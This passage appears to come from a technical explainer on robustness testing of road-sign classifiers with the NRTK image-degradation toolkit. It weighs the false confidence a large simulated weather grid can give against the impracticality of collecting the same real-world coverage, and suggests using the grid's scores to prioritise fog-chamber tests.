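As of February 2026, NRTK's makers had verified that its filters do the intended calculations and give repeatable results, but they were still comparing the filters' output with real degraded images. They recommend NRTK for early screening, finding possible failures, and comparing models. For safety-critical systems and decisions about deployment, they say users should add data representative of the real task. They consider NRTK unsuitable as the only validation of a model, for certification, or for precise predictions of real performance. They also recommend it for creating training images, so a team that uses it for both training and testing needs to guard against the problem that Baek and colleagues found.

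The main objection to a large grid is that it can create false confidence. A table of 192 passes is weaker evidence than it appears, because all the passes depend on the same four programs. If the simulated fog is too thin, the error affects 144 of the combinations, and adding more levels won't reveal it.

However, collecting the same coverage on real roads would be impractical. Photographing 421 signs in each of 192 combinations would take 80,832 sightings, each with the right visibility, rainfall, blur and light. By the earlier rough estimate of 220 signs a year, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles would need almost two years to encounter 421 signs in heavy rain and thick fog together, whatever the level of blur or noise. Leaving out such combinations because no real images exist would also create false confidence, based on less evidence than a test with transformed images provides.

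The objection is a good reason not to approve a classifier on the grid alone, but the grid is still worth running. Once the paired photographs have confirmed that the simulator isn't too harsh, a clear failure is enough to send the classifier back to its developers without waiting for bad weather. A pass justifies starting the more expensive real tests. The saved scores can help plan those tests. The combinations that the classifier passed by the smallest margin should be tested first in the fog chamber, because a small error in the simulator would turn those passes into failures.
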